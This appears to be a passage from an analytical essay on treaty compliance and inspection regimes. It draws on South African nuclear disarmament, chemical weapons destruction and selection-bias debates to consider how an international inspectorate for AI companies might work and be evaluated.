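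### Treaties that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties, but suspect that most treaties require little of them. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals and finds that the orchestra makes no more mistakes at concerts than before. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has switched to easier music.

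A treaty's difficulty here means its **depth of cooperation**, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting and so need heavier penalties. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each side answers cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern can arise even when no state is dishonest.

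Several arms agreements support their suspicion. The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. The 1979 SALT II treaty would have let the two sides' nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. States deliberately violated the much more demanding Washington naval treaty of the 1920s. Japan, for example, built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than it had announced.

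Downs and colleagues acknowledged three deep agreements with weak enforcement, on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear weapons, but wondered whether the Soviet Union's collapse would have brought the same changes without them. Later events partly support this doubt. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the missile treaty, which ended in 2019, and Russia left the conventional forces treaty in 2023. But the missile treaty had already eliminated more than 2,600 missiles and lasted three decades, which would be a long time for an AI agreement.

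### Why comparing members with non-members misleads

Comparing a treaty's members with other states can make the treaty look more effective than it is, because the states that join are often those already inclined to behave well. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) explains this selection problem with a medical example in which people choose whether to take a new drug. If most of the sick take it and most of the healthy do not, comparing the two groups may lead to the opposite error, making the drug appear to cause illness.

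Von Stein used data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to study Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which states promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The Fund usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein also tried to account for causes that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

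Beth Simmons, whose earlier study had found a large effect, disputed this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005). She and Hopkins argue that a treaty can both screen out unreliable states and restrain those that join. Countries may even change their policies before signing because they know a broken promise would damage their reputation. Simmons had originally estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, while von Stein's figure was 13. Simmons and Hopkins attribute most of the gap to other modelling choices, particularly the treatment of time. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to her original estimate.

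Their reply is logically persuasive because screening and restraint can clearly coexist. The numbers are less settled, and compliance with a rule about currency payments is a weak guide to whether states would comply with rules on laboratories they can keep secret.

Selection bias distorts any comparison between UNSCOM and the treaty agencies. The Council sends inspectors mainly to governments it already distrusts, whereas treaty agencies spend most of their time in countries with nothing to hide. It therefore does not follow from UNSCOM's difficulties in Iraq that a treaty agency would have done better there, or from the IAEA's smooth visits to Canada that consent makes inspections work.

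### South Africa's dismantled weapons

South Africa is the standard example of cooperative disarmament. SIPRI (2023) describes South Africa, Iraq and Libya as the three challenges that nuclear inspectors faced between 1991 and 2004.

South Africa's government decided in November 1989 to stop making nuclear weapons. It had six complete devices and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, and by 6 September 1991 technicians had melted down all the weapons uranium. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September.

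Inspectors started work in South Africa in November 1991. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they made 22 trips and carried out more than 150 inspections in under two years. South Africa let them into every site they asked to see, including some that it had not listed. Their first calculations did not match the declared amounts of uranium, so they examined thousands of records from the enrichment plant. Further visits and documents reduced the discrepancy to a level the inspectors considered normal for such an old plant.

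The government was less open about the weapons themselves. It left them out of its 1991 inventory, as the Belfer Center at Harvard notes. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993, the day after officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents. He said South Africa had fully dismantled the weapons before joining the treaty, according to Stumpf, who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. Officials had kept quiet partly because they feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Inspectors visited the main weapons facilities the day after his speech and later confirmed that workers had filled two nuclear test shafts with sand and concrete.

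South Africa's case shows that a government can convince inspectors it has disarmed, even after dismantling its weapons in secret, if it wants to be believed. It does not show that the treaty caused the disarmament, because South Africa decided to disarm twenty months before it joined. At the time, the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white minority government was preparing to negotiate an end to its rule.

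Iraq had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards, and it cheated. The contrast between the two governments is therefore not explained by the difference between a treaty and a Council order. They differed mainly in whether they wanted inspectors to learn the truth.

South Africa could also prove much of its account because the uranium and the plant's operating records still existed. If an AI model were deleted, only its records would remain.

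### The destruction of chemical weapons

Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under OPCW inspection. When the final deadline passed in April 2012, the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile and Russia about 62 per cent.

The other members handled the delay much as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the late states finish under stricter reporting requirements instead of punishing them. The main obstacles were practical. The United States spent roughly $40 billion on its programme, and foreign governments helped pay for Russia's destruction plants.

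Fear of the Council cannot explain this result, because Russia and the United States could have vetoed any sanctions. Self-interest explains more, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile before the convention existed, and the old munitions were dangerous to store. Russia's conduct after 2014 is better evidence that the promise itself mattered. Its relations with Western governments had collapsed over Crimea, but it kept destroying weapons under inspection until it finished in 2017.

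A state that has destroyed all its declared weapons may still have undeclared ones, as Syria's later attacks showed. The British government also blamed Russia for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

Only two of the eight states, Iraq and Syria, had also received Council orders to give up chemical weapons. The Council had singled out both governments because it distrusted them, so their cases do not show that such orders are ineffective.

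### Cooperation inside an AI company

South Africa's weapons builders worked for the state, so they had to cooperate once the government decided to. Many AI developers are private companies. A treaty would express their government's consent, but the companies and their staff might not agree with it.

The chemical industry offers a useful precedent for involving AI companies in shaping oversight rules. During negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies hosted trial inspections, and their representatives met government officials at a conference in Canberra in 1989. The main association of American chemical manufacturers later urged the Senate to approve the convention. Its members had a commercial motive, because the convention restricts trade with countries outside it, but they had also helped to shape rules they could accept. AI companies could do the same, although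 they would probably press for rules that let them keep too much secret.

Inspectors in a laboratory would depend heavily on its engineers. Logs may show that thousands of chips ran a job with an obscure name for three weeks, but the engineers would have to explain what the job was, which results the team discarded and whether another team continued the work elsewhere. The Council can order engineers to attend interviews, but an engineer can answer every question truthfully without mentioning the experiment the inspectors need to know about.

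Engineers might volunteer more information if they thought the rules were clear and applied equally to their competitors. Either a treaty or a resolution could meet those conditions. A treaty has the advantage that its long negotiation gives companies time to influence the terms, whereas the Council may adopt a resolution in days. But employees who distrust their managers might welcome inspectors the company did not invite.

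### Evidence that would help decide

An AI inspectorate's early years could provide better evidence than the historical cases if researchers recorded how governments and companies behaved before the rules took effect.

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A state keeps admitting inspectors after its companies take the lead and have more to hide | Consent restrains states |
| Companies report near misses that outsiders could not have discovered | Belief in the rules, more than fear, produces openness |
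| Members had already given up large training runs before they joined | The treaty mainly selects willing states |
| A state that rejected the treaty makes full disclosures under a Council order, with no new threats or rewards | The Council's authority secures cooperation |
| The same state discloses only after a threat of sanctions | Pressure, more than legal authority, secures cooperation |

A size threshold could provide a more careful test. If inspections covered only data centres above 100 megawatts, researchers could compare those just above the threshold with those just below it, since their owners would probably have similar attitudes to safety. If the inspected group began reporting many more incidents, the inspections would be a likely cause. Companies might build slightly smaller data centres to escape inspection, so the comparison should include only those built before anyone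 proposed the threshold.
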